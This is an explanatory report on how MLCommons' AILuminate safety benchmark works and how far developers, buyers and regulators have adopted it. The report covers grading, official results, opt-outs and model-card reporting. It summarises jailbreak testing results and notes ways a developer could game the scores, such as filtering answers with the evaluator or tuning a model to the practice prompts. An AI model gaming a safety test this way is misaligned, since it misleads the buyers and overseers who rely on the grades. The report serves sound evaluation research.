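# Adoption of industry consortium safety benchmarks by AI developers, buyers and regulators

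## What is a consortium safety benchmark, and what would count as adopting one?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, consisting of a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. The questions in a safety benchmark request content that a system should not provide, such as bomb-making instructions or encouragement to self-harm, and the score records how often the system provides it. *Towards Safe and Ethical AI* (Lee and Lee) contrasts benchmarks with audits, in which experts examine one system largely by hand. Auditors can investigate risks that nobody specified in advance, whereas a benchmark runs mostly automatically and puts the same questions to every system, so its results can be compared across systems.

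Much safety testing consists of in-house evaluations, in which a developer designs the test, runs it on its own model and scores the answers. In a third-party evaluation, someone else runs the test, such as a government institute or a research organisation like METR or Apollo Research. Developers publish some of the results in a model card, a document that accompanies a model's release and describes its tests and limits. Longer model cards are usually called system cards.

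It is hard to compare two companies' models from these documents because the companies have not agreed on which tests to use and choose different ones. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) described the safety benchmarks that developers report as "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic". They cited a count by Röttger and colleagues, who found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024.

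A consortium safety benchmark is a shared safety test built and maintained by a body whose members include several AI companies, usually along with academics and civil society groups. The best known is AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from the non-profit MLCommons.

### MLCommons and its working group

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a community formed in 2018 to measure the speed of machine-learning systems, and took its present form in 2020. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, and its board includes academics and people from small and large companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on version 1.0, describes how the organisation's AI Risk and Reliability working group built the benchmark. Anyone could join the group, which had eight volunteer-led workstreams and settled design questions, such as which hazards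 to test, by consensus. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, helped develop the benchmark.

MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists participants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, as well as from universities, consultancies and non-profits. Companies whose models receive grades have therefore helped write the grading rules. In its FAQ, MLCommons responds to this concern by saying that the process is open, that several outside vendors write the prompts, and that its directors owe their duty to the organisation. One advantage of including these companies is that they will find it harder to dismiss a test their own staff helped design.

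The first public version, v0.5, appeared in April 2024 as a proof of concept with 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. Its makers listed ways the test could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on those failure modes for the next version, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). Version 1.0 followed in December 2024 (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024), and version 1.1 added French two months later (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025).

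MLCommons has kept revising its safety benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses version 1.4 of the safety benchmark as its baseline. The prompt counts and grading rules below come from versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the safety benchmark.

### From prompt to verdict

AILuminate covers twelve hazard categories in three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive). The non-physical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which an operator may want a system to produce in one setting but not in another.

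Each category has a written standard for which answers are acceptable. An answer about violent crime may describe it or give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. In specialised advice, which covers financial, medical, legal and electoral questions, whether an answer is acceptable depends almost entirely on whether it includes a disclaimer. Human raters are told to ignore whether the advice is accurate, so a mistaken medical answer can pass if it includes advice to see a professional. MLCommons calls an answer that breaks these rules a violating response.

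MLCommons had three outside suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as a single test needs, then split them into a practice set and a hidden official set. Each set has 12,000 prompts per language, with 1,000 for each hazard. Hiding the official set guards against overfitting, where a model gets better at the test questions without becoming safer in general. The prompts imitate users with malicious or vulnerable intent, including naive users who ask outright and moderately knowledgeable ones who might claim to be safety researchers.

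MLCommons calls both the practice prompts and the results public, but Ghosh and colleagues explain that only a 10% sample of the practice prompts is openly available. Developers must request the rest.

Every test item is single-turn, meaning one prompt and one answer. MLCommons defines the system under test as the whole chain from prompt to response: the model, its settings, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any filters around it. Changing any of these produces a different system, so a grade for a model accessed through its developer's API does not carry over to a product that a customer builds on the same model with a new system prompt.

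An automatic evaluator then classifies the answers as violating or non-violating. Version 0.5 had relied on a single model, Meta's Llama Guard. Lee and Lee report that the benchmark's makers had people check 1,320 of its classifications. The human raters agreed with Llama Guard on 358 of the 660 answers it had marked unsafe and 572 of the 660 it had marked safe, or about 70% overall.

Since version 1.0, AILuminate has used an ensemble of several models to judge each answer. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on human-labelled answers, and others are general language models instructed to judge safety. MLCommons keeps secret exactly which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts. A developer who had the evaluator could use it to filter answers and score perfectly without having a perfectly safe system.

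### The grades

The raw score is the percentage of answers that the evaluator marks as violating. AILuminate converts it into one of five grades, mostly by dividing it by the score of a reference system. The reference system is a composite of two open-weight models, which anybody can download. They are the two best performers on the benchmark among models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference score is the worse of the two models' scores, both overall and for each hazard, which guarantees that at least two freely available systems earn a grade of Good or better.

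Suppose the reference system gives violating responses to 1% of prompts, or 120 out of 12,000. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Grade | Rule | Example against a 1% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% violating responses, whatever the reference | 11 violating responses or fewer |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 0.4% (48 responses) |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1.2% (144 responses) |
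| Fair | From 1.5 up to 3 times the reference rate | 2% (240 responses) |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more | 3.5% (420 responses) |

Because four of the five grades are relative, a system's grade can fall even if the system doesn't change. If better small models brought the reference rate down to 0.6%, the chatbot at 0.4% would be at two-thirds of that rate and would drop from Very Good to Good. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, so that the standard rises as the field improves. A grade is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version of the benchmark produced it.

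The Excellent grade works differently. It requires fewer than 12 violating responses in 12,000, although the technical paper's grading table allows exactly 0.1%, or 12 responses. For a single hazard, which has 1,000 prompts, the stricter wording allows none.

The evaluator's mistakes make this bar even harder to reach. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the ensemble to miss as few violations as possible, accepting that it would flag many safe answers. This bias largely cancels out in the relative grades because it affects the reference system too. Nothing offsets it under an absolute threshold, so an evaluator that wrongly flagged one safe answer in every thousand would give a flawless chatbot 12 apparent violations. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* records that no system reached Excellent in AILuminate v1.0, and these false flags may be part of the reason.

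MLCommons describes the middle grade, Good, in two different ways. One answer in its FAQ equates Good with "a competitive level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot, and another equates it with "the minimum acceptable level of safety". A buyer who read only the first might treat Good as a recommendation and Fair as merely below average, but under the second, Fair is a failing grade. The calculation gives neither description much support, because a grade of Good shows only that a system gives violating responses about as often as a good small open-weight model.

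### Four ways to run it

MLCommons offers the test in four forms, which it sets out in MLCommons' *Technical Users*:

| Form | Prompts | Evaluator | Publishable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo test | 1,200, openly licensed | Open-source, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice test | 12,000 practice prompts | Open-source | No |
| Online practice test | 12,000 | AILuminate's private ensemble | No |
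| Official test | 12,000 hidden prompts | AILuminate's private ensemble | Yes |

The demo lets a newcomer try the method on a laptop or build it into other software. On its technical page, MLCommons describes the demo's prompts as a sample of the official test, but in its FAQ it describes them as a sample of the practice test. The FAQ must be right if the official prompts are to stay hidden. Developers can run the offline practice test repeatedly while they adjust a model, and can see the result for each answer. The online practice test uses the same evaluator as the official test, and MLCommons describes it as a very close approximation to the official test.

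To take the official test, a developer or other applicant contacts MLCommons, which sends the hidden prompts to the system without needing access to its code or weights. The applicant gets a grade report but no log of failed items, so an official run is of little use for finding out what to fix. It is useful mainly because the developer can show the result to others. The split between practice and official tests also limits what outsiders can learn about adoption, because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing practice results.

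### What a good grade leaves open

MLCommons warns on its page of English results, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, that good grades indicate that a system is low risk relative to the reference models, within the tested scope, "not that it is risk free". Lee and Lee make the more general point that a benchmark can reveal a weakness but cannot show that none exists, because a finite set of test items cannot cover endless possible inputs.

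Contractors wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, and MLCommons states on its French results page that they are not real prompts. Recorded requests from malicious or suicidal users would be more realistic, but privacy makes them almost impossible to obtain. The written standard also follows US cultural norms and had no public comment period.

AILuminate also doesn't cover sustained conversations, because each test is one prompt and one answer. It therefore can't detect whether a user could get an unsafe answer by persisting for fifty messages, or grow dependent on the chatbot over months. The grades apply to what chatbots write and exclude AI agents that take actions with software tools, though MLCommons has a workstream on agents.

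Evaluator error adds uncertainty that the single-word grades don't show. Ghosh and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds for each score and acknowledge that the range between them can span more than one grade. Two systems with neighbouring grades may therefore be indistinguishable. Two years after v0.5, Maple and colleagues again found that language models acting as judges tend to classify safe answers as unsafe.

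AILuminate also does not measure usefulness. A chatbot that refused every request would produce no violations and earn the top grade. MLCommons regards such a system as an outlier, which seems fair for commercial products, but buyers still have to check separately whether a cautious system is useful.

The most important gap for security is that the benchmark does not simulate an expert attacker. Neither of its two simulated users adapts to the system being tested. In a pilot study for the technical paper, the French company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. MLCommons now has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a system's safeguards. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on 264 prompts in eleven hazard categories, first with the prompts unaltered and then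 with them disguised using known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

The team had first screened those prompts on several systems, so the 11% is a poor guide to ordinary AILuminate scores. The rise under attack is more informative, though it was measured only with widely known, single-turn attacks. Three of the larger systems did slightly better under attack than without it, which could reflect real robustness, a failure to interpret the disguised request, or a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

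### Shared tests from other makers

Universities also build shared safety tests. HELM Safety, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combines five existing benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, including fraud, harassment and discrimination. Kaiyom and colleagues ran it on 24 prominent models. StrongREJECT is a jailbreak test built by academic researchers. Outsiders can use both to compare models, but neither is a consortium benchmark because no industry body builds or maintains it.

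Academic and consortium benchmarks share some of the same people, but the organisations behind them differ. Percy Liang, who co-wrote HELM Safety, is also one of the three chairs on the AILuminate paper, and two more of his HELM co-authors are among its contributors. With a consortium benchmark, companies take part in the process, there is a budget for new prompts, and one body controls the official results. Academic teams mostly publish their prompts instead, so anybody can run the test and report the outcome. Lee and Lee describe the risk that these public prompts will end up in developers' training data and inflate the models' scores.

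Some tests fit neither description. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale made it with the US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). DualChem is not a consortium benchmark, even with the government's involvement, because only one company and one agency made it.

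Who made a test and who runs it are separate matters. When MLCommons runs the official AILuminate test, it is conducting a third-party evaluation with a consortium benchmark. A developer that runs the practice version itself is also using a consortium benchmark, but without a third party. Here, "in-house evaluation" means an evaluation in which the developer both wrote and ran the test.

### Five levels of adoption

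"Adoption" can mean anything from trying a benchmark once to being legally required to use it, and a benchmark's supporters have an incentive to let weaker forms of adoption be mistaken for stronger ones. This report therefore distinguishes five levels of adoption: a benchmark can be run, reported, used, cited or required.

A benchmark has been *run* when someone has applied it to a system. An entry on the official results site is enough to establish this, as is a credible statement by the tester that names the system and the version. The developer may not have asked for the test. For the first release, MLCommons itself picked the vendors of greatest public interest, worked with them to choose the models, and offered its sponsors the option of inclusion. Private practice runs are not published, so the true number of runs is probably higher than the public one. MLCommons reports that 109 models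 have been benchmarked, but this figure doesn't show which developers took part or whether they used the results.

*Reported* means that the developer publishes the result, normally in a model card. The evidence is that document, showing the grade, language and benchmark version. Publication by MLCommons does not count, because this level measures whether a company is willing to publish its result on a shared test alongside the figures it chooses itself.

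At the third level, *used*, a buyer, auditor or institute relies on the benchmark's result or method. A procurement file that compares bidders by their grades would show this, as would an audit report that bases a finding on an official result. An institute that adopted the hazard categories and wrote its own prompts would be using the method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) publicizes the benchmark by relaying AILuminate ratings for several frontier models, but this does not count as use because the report describes the grades without basing a decision on them.

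A benchmark is *cited* when lawmakers, a standards body or a government agency name it in a rule, a standard or official guidance. A claim that the benchmark is compatible with such a document does not count. For example, MLCommons says in its FAQ that AILuminate is consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but acknowledges that neither the framework nor its companion profile on generative AI specifically references AILuminate.

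*Required* is the strongest level of adoption, where a rule or contract makes the test, or a certain grade on it, mandatory. Evidence for this level must include the binding clause and a consequence for not meeting it, such as exclusion from a tender. A general duty to run "standardised" or "state-of-the-art" evaluations does not count, because a developer could satisfy it with another test.

These five levels don't have to occur in order. An agency could cite a benchmark that hardly any developer reports, and a bank could use the grades of models whose developers never mention them. Working group membership and plans can look like adoption, but they belong to none of the five levels. Anthropic and OpenAI staff in the working group helped with the work, but their membership doesn't show that either company runs the test on its new models. MLCommons intended a Hindi version from the start,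 but in June 2026 it still listed Hindi support as in development.

Showing non-adoption takes as much care as showing adoption. If a search of a whole model card finds no mention of AILuminate, this shows only that the benchmark was absent from that version of the card on that date. The developer may still have run a practice test that it had no right to publish.

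## Which AI models have official AILuminate grades?

MLCommons posted the first entries on its official results site with the launch of version 1.0 on 4 December 2024 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). It graded 15 systems from seven developers on the English test. Four received Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none reached Excellent.

| Developer | Larger system | Smaller system |
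|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku: Very Good |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an option: Good | Gemma 2 9B: Very Good |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct: Good | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: Good |
| Microsoft | Phi 3.5 MoE Instruct: Very Good | Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct: Good |
| Mistral AI, plain API | Mistral Large 24.11: Fair | Ministral 8B 24.10: Fair |
| Mistral AI, with output moderation | Mistral Large 24.11: Good | Ministral 8B 24.10: Good |
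| OpenAI | GPT-4o: Good | GPT-4o mini: Good |
| Allen Institute for AI | None | OLMo 7B 0724 Instruct: Poor |

The 15 systems include only 13 different models because MLCommons tested both Mistral models twice. That is probably why MLCommons lists 13 graded systems in its description of the demo prompts. All 13 models date from 2024, so by October 2026 the launch grades applied to products about two years old.

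A copy of the English results page archived on 4 September 2025 has these same 15 entries. MLCommons had announced further English grades in May 2025, so the copy may show an older version of the page.

### Who decided which systems to test

MLCommons chose the launch vendors itself. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it looked for vendors with public interest either worldwide or in regions where it expected to add a language, and agreed with each on one "cutting edge" model and one "accessible" or "value" model. For the second, it preferred open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The launch list fits this pattern, except that OLMo isn't paired with a larger model. Sponsors could also choose to be included, but the list doesn't show which entries were theirs.

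A grade therefore doesn't show that the developer sought one. Anthropic may have requested the tests behind its two Very Good grades, or it may have only agreed to them when MLCommons proposed them. MLCommons consulted the vendors about which models to include, so the grades are some evidence that developers cooperated, but little evidence that they wanted the grades.

In spring 2025 MLCommons announced a benchmarking policy for later rounds, aiming to cover as many of the language models on the market as possible and to keep up with new versions. Under the policy, MLCommons notifies developers that it will include their systems and gives them a practice test, so they have a chance to find and fix weaknesses before the official run. This could make the product safer, but it could also make a graded system look better than a comparable one whose developer had no warning, even though neither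 developer sees the official prompts.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced plans for an AILuminate Global Assurance Program, which would include a risk label and have developers build practice and official tests into their work before a release. The announcement added no grades. If developers ordered official tests through the program, the resulting grades would be better evidence that developers want to be graded.

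### Two Mistral models, four grades

MLCommons tested Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B both through the plain API, the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts, and with output moderation added, a filter that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. MLCommons calls the set-up with the filter a recipe, meaning a model that the tester has combined with other safeguards according to the developer's instructions. Both models were graded Fair through the plain API and Good with the filter.

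A company that saw only Mistral Large's grade of Good and then connected its product to the plain API would be using the system graded Fair. On the launch version of the results page, MLCommons therefore tells readers to check the developer's documentation and go by the grade for the configuration they use. Gemini 1.5 Pro's grade of Good likewise applies to the API with an option set as Google instructed, and doesn't cover the API with that option off.

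The grades don't measure how much the filter helped. With the 1% reference rate from the earlier example, Fair would cover roughly 180 to 360 violating responses and Good roughly 60 to 180. Moving from Fair to Good could then mean anywhere from a few to about 300 fewer violating responses.

MLCommons has rules for quoting grades that guard against some of this confusion. Anyone who publishes a top-level grade must state the system under test, the language, the benchmark's full name and version, and the date they retrieved the result.

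### Releases after the English launch

MLCommons has since extended AILuminate to other languages and to jailbreaks, but it has put names to few of the results.

| Test | First release | Public results, with date of the page |
|---|---|---|
| French | February 2025 | Three named systems (9 January 2026) |
| Chinese, v0.5 demo | May 2025 | 15 anonymous systems (1 May 2026) |
| Hindi | None; planned for 2025 | None; in development (7 June 2026) |
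| Jailbreak, v0.5 draft | October 2025 | 39 anonymous text systems (6 June 2026) |

On the French test, MLCommons gave Very Good to Mistral Large with output moderation, and Good to Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct. Gemma's French grade is one step below its English one. The two tests use different prompts, and MLCommons allows comparisons only between results from the same version and language, so the difference doesn't show that Gemma is less safe in French. The French page's introduction calls the test English, apparently because MLCommons reused text from the English page.

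MLCommons (2025) also expanded the English list. On 29 May 2025 it announced grades for an "updated and expanded suite" of language models, but its press release did not include their names or number. Stanford HAI's AI Index gives some details of the expanded results, which it credits to MLCommons and dates to 2025. They include a grade of Very Good for Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not on the launch list. The index lists systems with external guardrails separately from bare models, which have no filter around them. Stanford HAI warns against comparing the two groups directly, because they contain different models tested under different conditions.

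Stanford HAI reports a grade of Very Good for Mistral Large with guardrails, but MLCommons gave Mistral Large with output moderation a Good in its December 2024 launch list. Neither organisation explains the difference. MLCommons may have changed its evaluator or reference system, or the moderation filter may have improved.

Stanford HAI adds that the "parent models" of Mistral Large and the two Claude models received a grade of Good. This is hard to reconcile with the launch list, where Mistral Large without the filter got Fair and neither Claude model had a separate entry without guardrails. Anyone citing a current grade for these models should take it from MLCommons' own page and note the date.

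MLCommons developed the Chinese test through its partnership with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, in collaboration with the National University of Singapore. On the Chinese page, MLCommons graded three systems Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. All 15 came with documentation stating that they fully supported Chinese. MLCommons numbered the systems instead of naming them because the benchmark was still under development, so a buyer can't tell which companies made them.

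In February 2025, insideHPC reported MLCommons' promise to release Chinese and Hindi versions of AILuminate later that year. MLCommons later announced a partnership with NASSCOM, India's technology trade association, to develop the Hindi version. Neither version was finished by 7 June 2026, when MLCommons offered benchmark results only in English and French.

### Systems left out of the results

The French and Chinese pages both include a list headed "Opt Out". It contains three systems that met MLCommons' requirements for inclusion but have no published grade:

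- Grok-3-Preview-02-24, from xAI
- Hunyuan-TurboS-20250226, from Tencent
- Llama 3.3 49b Nemotron Super, from NVIDIA

MLCommons says the providers have "chosen to explicitly prohibit benchmarking or have requested that their results be omitted", but doesn't say which reason applies to which company. If a provider prohibits benchmarking, MLCommons may never have tested its system, and the prohibition could be a general contract term unrelated to AILuminate. A request to omit results suggests that the company knew about this test and perhaps had seen a grade it disliked, though it might equally have objected to the method. The list is therefore not evidence that xAI, Tencent or NVIDIA concealed a poor result.

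A company can help build the benchmark, as NVIDIA has, and still have a system missing from the results. On 6 May 2026, MLCommons did not list xAI or Tencent among the participants in its working group.

Opt-outs also make the published grades less representative. If companies with weaker systems are more likely to withdraw, the remaining grades will make the market look safer than it is. Three omissions are too few to show whether this has happened, and nobody outside MLCommons and the companies knows how the omitted systems would have scored.

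The list is also a poor guide to companies' current attitudes. The Grok and Hunyuan names include dates in February 2025, and the same three systems were still on the Chinese page on 1 May 2026. Either no other provider had opted out in the meantime or MLCommons had not updated the list. If a model has neither a grade nor a place on the list, MLCommons may never have selected it.

### The jailbreak results

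MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark as a draft meant mainly to validate the method. The benchmark covered 39 text systems and five that also accept images. MLCommons removed the systems' names from the results, following its policy for benchmarks in development. Under the same policy, it concentrates on open-weight models.

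Of the 39 text systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use. MLCommons reports that 29 of them dropped by one grade and six by two, and that none received a grade above Good under attack. On average, the share of acceptable answers fell by 19.81 percentage points.

Individual grades from this draft would have been unreliable even if it had named the models. MLCommons reports evaluator error rates of 17.1% for answers wrongly marked safe and 29.7% for answers wrongly marked unsafe, and does not yet consider these rates suitable for high-stakes decisions. The overall drop in grades under attack is more trustworthy than any one grade, because the same evaluator judged answers with and without the attacks and 35 of the 39 grades fell.

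MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate evaluator and public leaderboards that name the systems. Maple and colleagues published a paper on version 1.0 in 2026, with results for eight open-weight systems, but the leaderboards were late. On 7 June 2026, more than two months after the quarter ended, MLCommons's jailbreak page still showed the results for the 39 anonymous systems.

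### Models released in 2026

None of these results gives a grade for a named model released in 2026. The three systems on the French page of 9 January 2026 all use models from 2024. Stanford HAI's account of the English grades uses 2025 results, and the newest model it names is Phi 4, which Microsoft introduced in December 2024. The Chinese and jailbreak pages, dated 1 May and 6 June 2026, do not identify any graded systems. MLCommons may have added a newer model to the English page after Stanford HAI collected its data, so this finding applies only to these sources and dates.

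MLCommons counted 109 models as benchmarked on 6 May 2026, but it doesn't break the total down by model or by year, so the count doesn't show which models have grades. The English launch list and the French, Chinese and jailbreak results together contain 77 entries, including five image systems. Some models probably appear more than once, and 59 of the entries are anonymous. The expanded English round of May 2025 may account for part of the remainder, and unpublished runs for the rest.

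## Do developers report consortium results in their model cards?

NVIDIA did not mention AILuminate or MLCommons in its model card of 4 June 2026 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, although it has staff in the MLCommons working group. NVIDIA (2026) recommends this large open-weight model for chatbots and AI agents. The model supports English and French, the two languages in which MLCommons offers official grades.

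NVIDIA's omission shows that a company can help build the AILuminate benchmark without reporting a grade for a major new model. The omission is more informative than it would be from a company outside the working group, which might never have considered using the benchmark. It is not evidence of what OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other developers report in their own model cards.

### What NVIDIA reports

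NVIDIA reports scores on 17 benchmarks in the Nemotron 3 Ultra card, covering skills such as coding, reasoning and handling long documents, but none tests for harmful content. NVIDIA also names three sets of safety tests without giving scores. One is BBQ, an academic test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The others are NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2 and an internal dataset on minority sexuality.

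NVIDIA also warns that the model is susceptible to jailbreaks and advises customers to add their own safeguards. A buyer can learn from the card which tests NVIDIA used, but not how well the model did on them. Those results may be in the separate technical report that NVIDIA published with the model.

NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 nano omni 30b a3b reasoning*, the card for a smaller model that also accepts images, audio and video, lists more safety tests: Aegis v2, Garak, RTVLM, VLGuard, and custom datasets on child safety and dehumanisation. Aegis v2 appears to be another name for the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, because NVIDIA's link to that dataset uses the Aegis name. RTVLM and VLGuard come from outside NVIDIA and test models that take images, which AILuminate's chat benchmark doesn't cover.

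For Aegis, NVIDIA states a pass mark of at least 95% overall, with no failures in the category for sexual content involving minors. It doesn't give the model's score next to the pass mark, so readers can't tell by how much the model passed. It also refers to Aegis v2 in one field and Aegis 1.0 in another, so it's unclear which version the pass mark applies to.

NVIDIA discloses more about its safety classifiers, which label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) reports scores on four outside tests, ranging from 66.97 on XSafety to 95.36 on MultiJail. *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* reports results for eleven outside benchmarks as well as for Aegis. NVIDIA also ran this second classifier on three ordinary image-question benchmarks, which it assumed were harmless, and found that the classifier wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the items.

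| NVIDIA model card | Date | AILuminate or MLCommons named? | Safety benchmarks named | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | No | BBQ, Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2 | None |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | April 2026 | Not among the safety tests listed | BBQ, Aegis, Garak, RTVLM, VLGuard | None in the safety section |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety (classifier) | April 2026 | Not among the benchmarks scored | Aegis 2 and eleven others, including XSTest and WildGuard | Yes |
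| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (classifier) | October 2025 | No | PolyGuardPrompts, RTP-LX, MultiJail, XSafety | Yes |

The classifier scores measure how well a model recognises unsafe text. AILuminate grades what a chatbot writes, so it would be an odd test for a classifier on its own. But MLCommons could grade Nemotron 3 Ultra with one of these classifiers attached, as it did for Mistral's models with their moderation filter. NVIDIA tells customers to add safeguards to Ultra, so they might find a grade for the combination more useful than one for the model alone.

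### How Anthropic presents its safety results

Anthropic, which also has staff in the working group, describes its safety results mainly by comparing new models with its own earlier ones. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, refers to "our standard evaluations" of harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias. It reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single prompts slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. AILuminate measures something similar, since each of its items is also a single prompt and answer.

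The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 follows the same pattern, with Claude Mythos 5 as the comparison. Anthropic also cites METR's outside testing of the model's ability to automate AI research. Neither summary shows whether the body of the card reports a shared safety benchmark.

Comparing a model with its predecessor shows customers whether the new release is safer, but it doesn't help them choose between Anthropic's model and a competitor's.

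### Outside tests that developers do report

Developers are willing to publish results from some tests they didn't write. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what AI companies disclose about tests for dangerous capabilities. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records which tests each company reported, whether the company ran the final round on the version of the model it released, and how the tests relate to its safety policy.

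One entry lists four benchmarks that cover knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons: BioLP-Bench, the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, and the text-only version of VCT, a virology test. An entry on cybersecurity gives numerical results on another benchmark, CyberGym.

These tests don't replace AILuminate because they measure what a model knows or can do. A model that answers difficult virology questions correctly would score high on VCT, indicating a dangerous capability, but could still do well on AILuminate's weapons prompts by refusing every request for help.

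Tests like WMDP are also easier to report, because a developer can run them itself and put the scores in its model card the same day. It can publish an AILuminate grade only after MLCommons has run the test and posted the result.

### The rules for publishing a grade

MLCommons controls the publication of AILuminate results partly through its trademark. After MLCommons posts an official result, the developer may link to it or state the top-level grade. MLCommons mentions only these two options, so a developer that wants to show its grades for particular hazards apparently has to link to the MLCommons site. A developer that states the grade must also give the system, language, version and date, and add a footnote with a trademark notice.

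Two further restrictions make AILuminate awkward to fit into a normal model card:

- Developers may not compare AILuminate results with results from other benchmarks. Model cards often put many benchmarks in one table, and MLCommons doesn't say whether that counts as a comparison.
- Grades are comparable only within one version and language, so a developer that wanted to show that a new model is safer than the last one would need matching official grades for both.

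The second restriction matters more as models and benchmark versions change. Anthropic can compare Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on its own tests at any time by running both models again. With AILuminate, it would have to ask MLCommons to regrade the older model if the benchmark had changed.

MLCommons lets users combine several official AILuminate results into one overall score, as long as they cite each result and explain the method. They may not present the combined score as official.

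### Why a silent model card doesn't mean an untested model

Developers may use practice results internally despite the ban on publishing them. A safety team may tell its managers that a model got Very Good on the offline practice test, provided it labels the result unofficial and names the type of test. It may not report that result in a model card, so a developer could use the practice tests heavily without its model cards showing it.

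The practice tests also let developers estimate how they would do before they commit to anything public. MLCommons builds the online practice test from a random half of the full prompt set. A developer whose model does badly in practice can fix it and try again, or never apply for the official test. Official grades may therefore look better than they would if every developer had to apply.

If a company's model card doesn't mention AILuminate, readers can't tell why from the card alone. The company may never have run the benchmark, may have run a practice test and disliked the result, or may have done well in practice and decided that an official run wasn't worth the effort. It may also have an official grade that it chose to leave out.

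MLCommons has been less strict with MLPerf, its speed benchmark. In May 2024, its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allowed a company to publish a result that MLCommons hadn't reviewed if the company disclosed that the result was unverified. Outsiders could therefore see some unofficial use of MLPerf. A similar rule for AILuminate would make adoption easier to measure.

The stricter rule is defensible because developers can tune a model to the practice prompts, so a practice grade could overstate its safety. A buyer might also miss the word "unverified" next to a grade of Very Good. MLCommons could reduce these problems by, for example, letting developers say that they ran a practice test but not what the result was.

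### Borrowed categories and prompts

A company can also use parts of AILuminate without running the whole test. Meta's Llama Guard, a safety classifier, uses the MLCommons hazard categories, so the consortium's work can affect which answers a product blocks even if nobody runs the benchmark on it.

Using AILuminate's categories is weaker than reporting a grade because the categories only list the kinds of harm to look for. A grade also depends on the hidden prompts, the private evaluator, the written rules for each category and the reference system's scores. Two companies could use the same twelve categories and disagree about which responses are acceptable. For instance, AILuminate generally accepts medical advice with a disclaimer, while another company's filter might block it.

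Here too, NVIDIA uses its own categories rather than AILuminate's. Its 2025 classifier sorts content into 23 categories. Some overlap with AILuminate's, including suicide and self-harm, hate, and privacy. Others, such as profanity, malware and political misinformation, are not separate categories in AILuminate. NVIDIA kept its existing categories for the classifier it released in March 2026. Customers can write different categories into the 2025 classifier's instructions, so they could switch to the MLCommons ones without NVIDIA knowing.

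Reuse of the prompts is similarly hard to detect. MLCommons releases the demo prompts under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them if they give credit. It suggests using them as examples for building training and test datasets, checking the quality of existing datasets, and teaching. A small developer could benefit from the consortium's work by writing an in-house test modelled on the demo prompts, but this would not produce an AILuminate grade.

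MLCommons's rules on publishing such results are not entirely clear. Its messaging guidelines prohibit publishing any result from the demo prompts, but its technical page prohibits publishing online practice results only when they carry the MLCommons name and trademark. If the narrower wording applies, a developer could publish a practice score under a generic label such as "external safety prompts", and a search of its model card for "AILuminate" would miss it.

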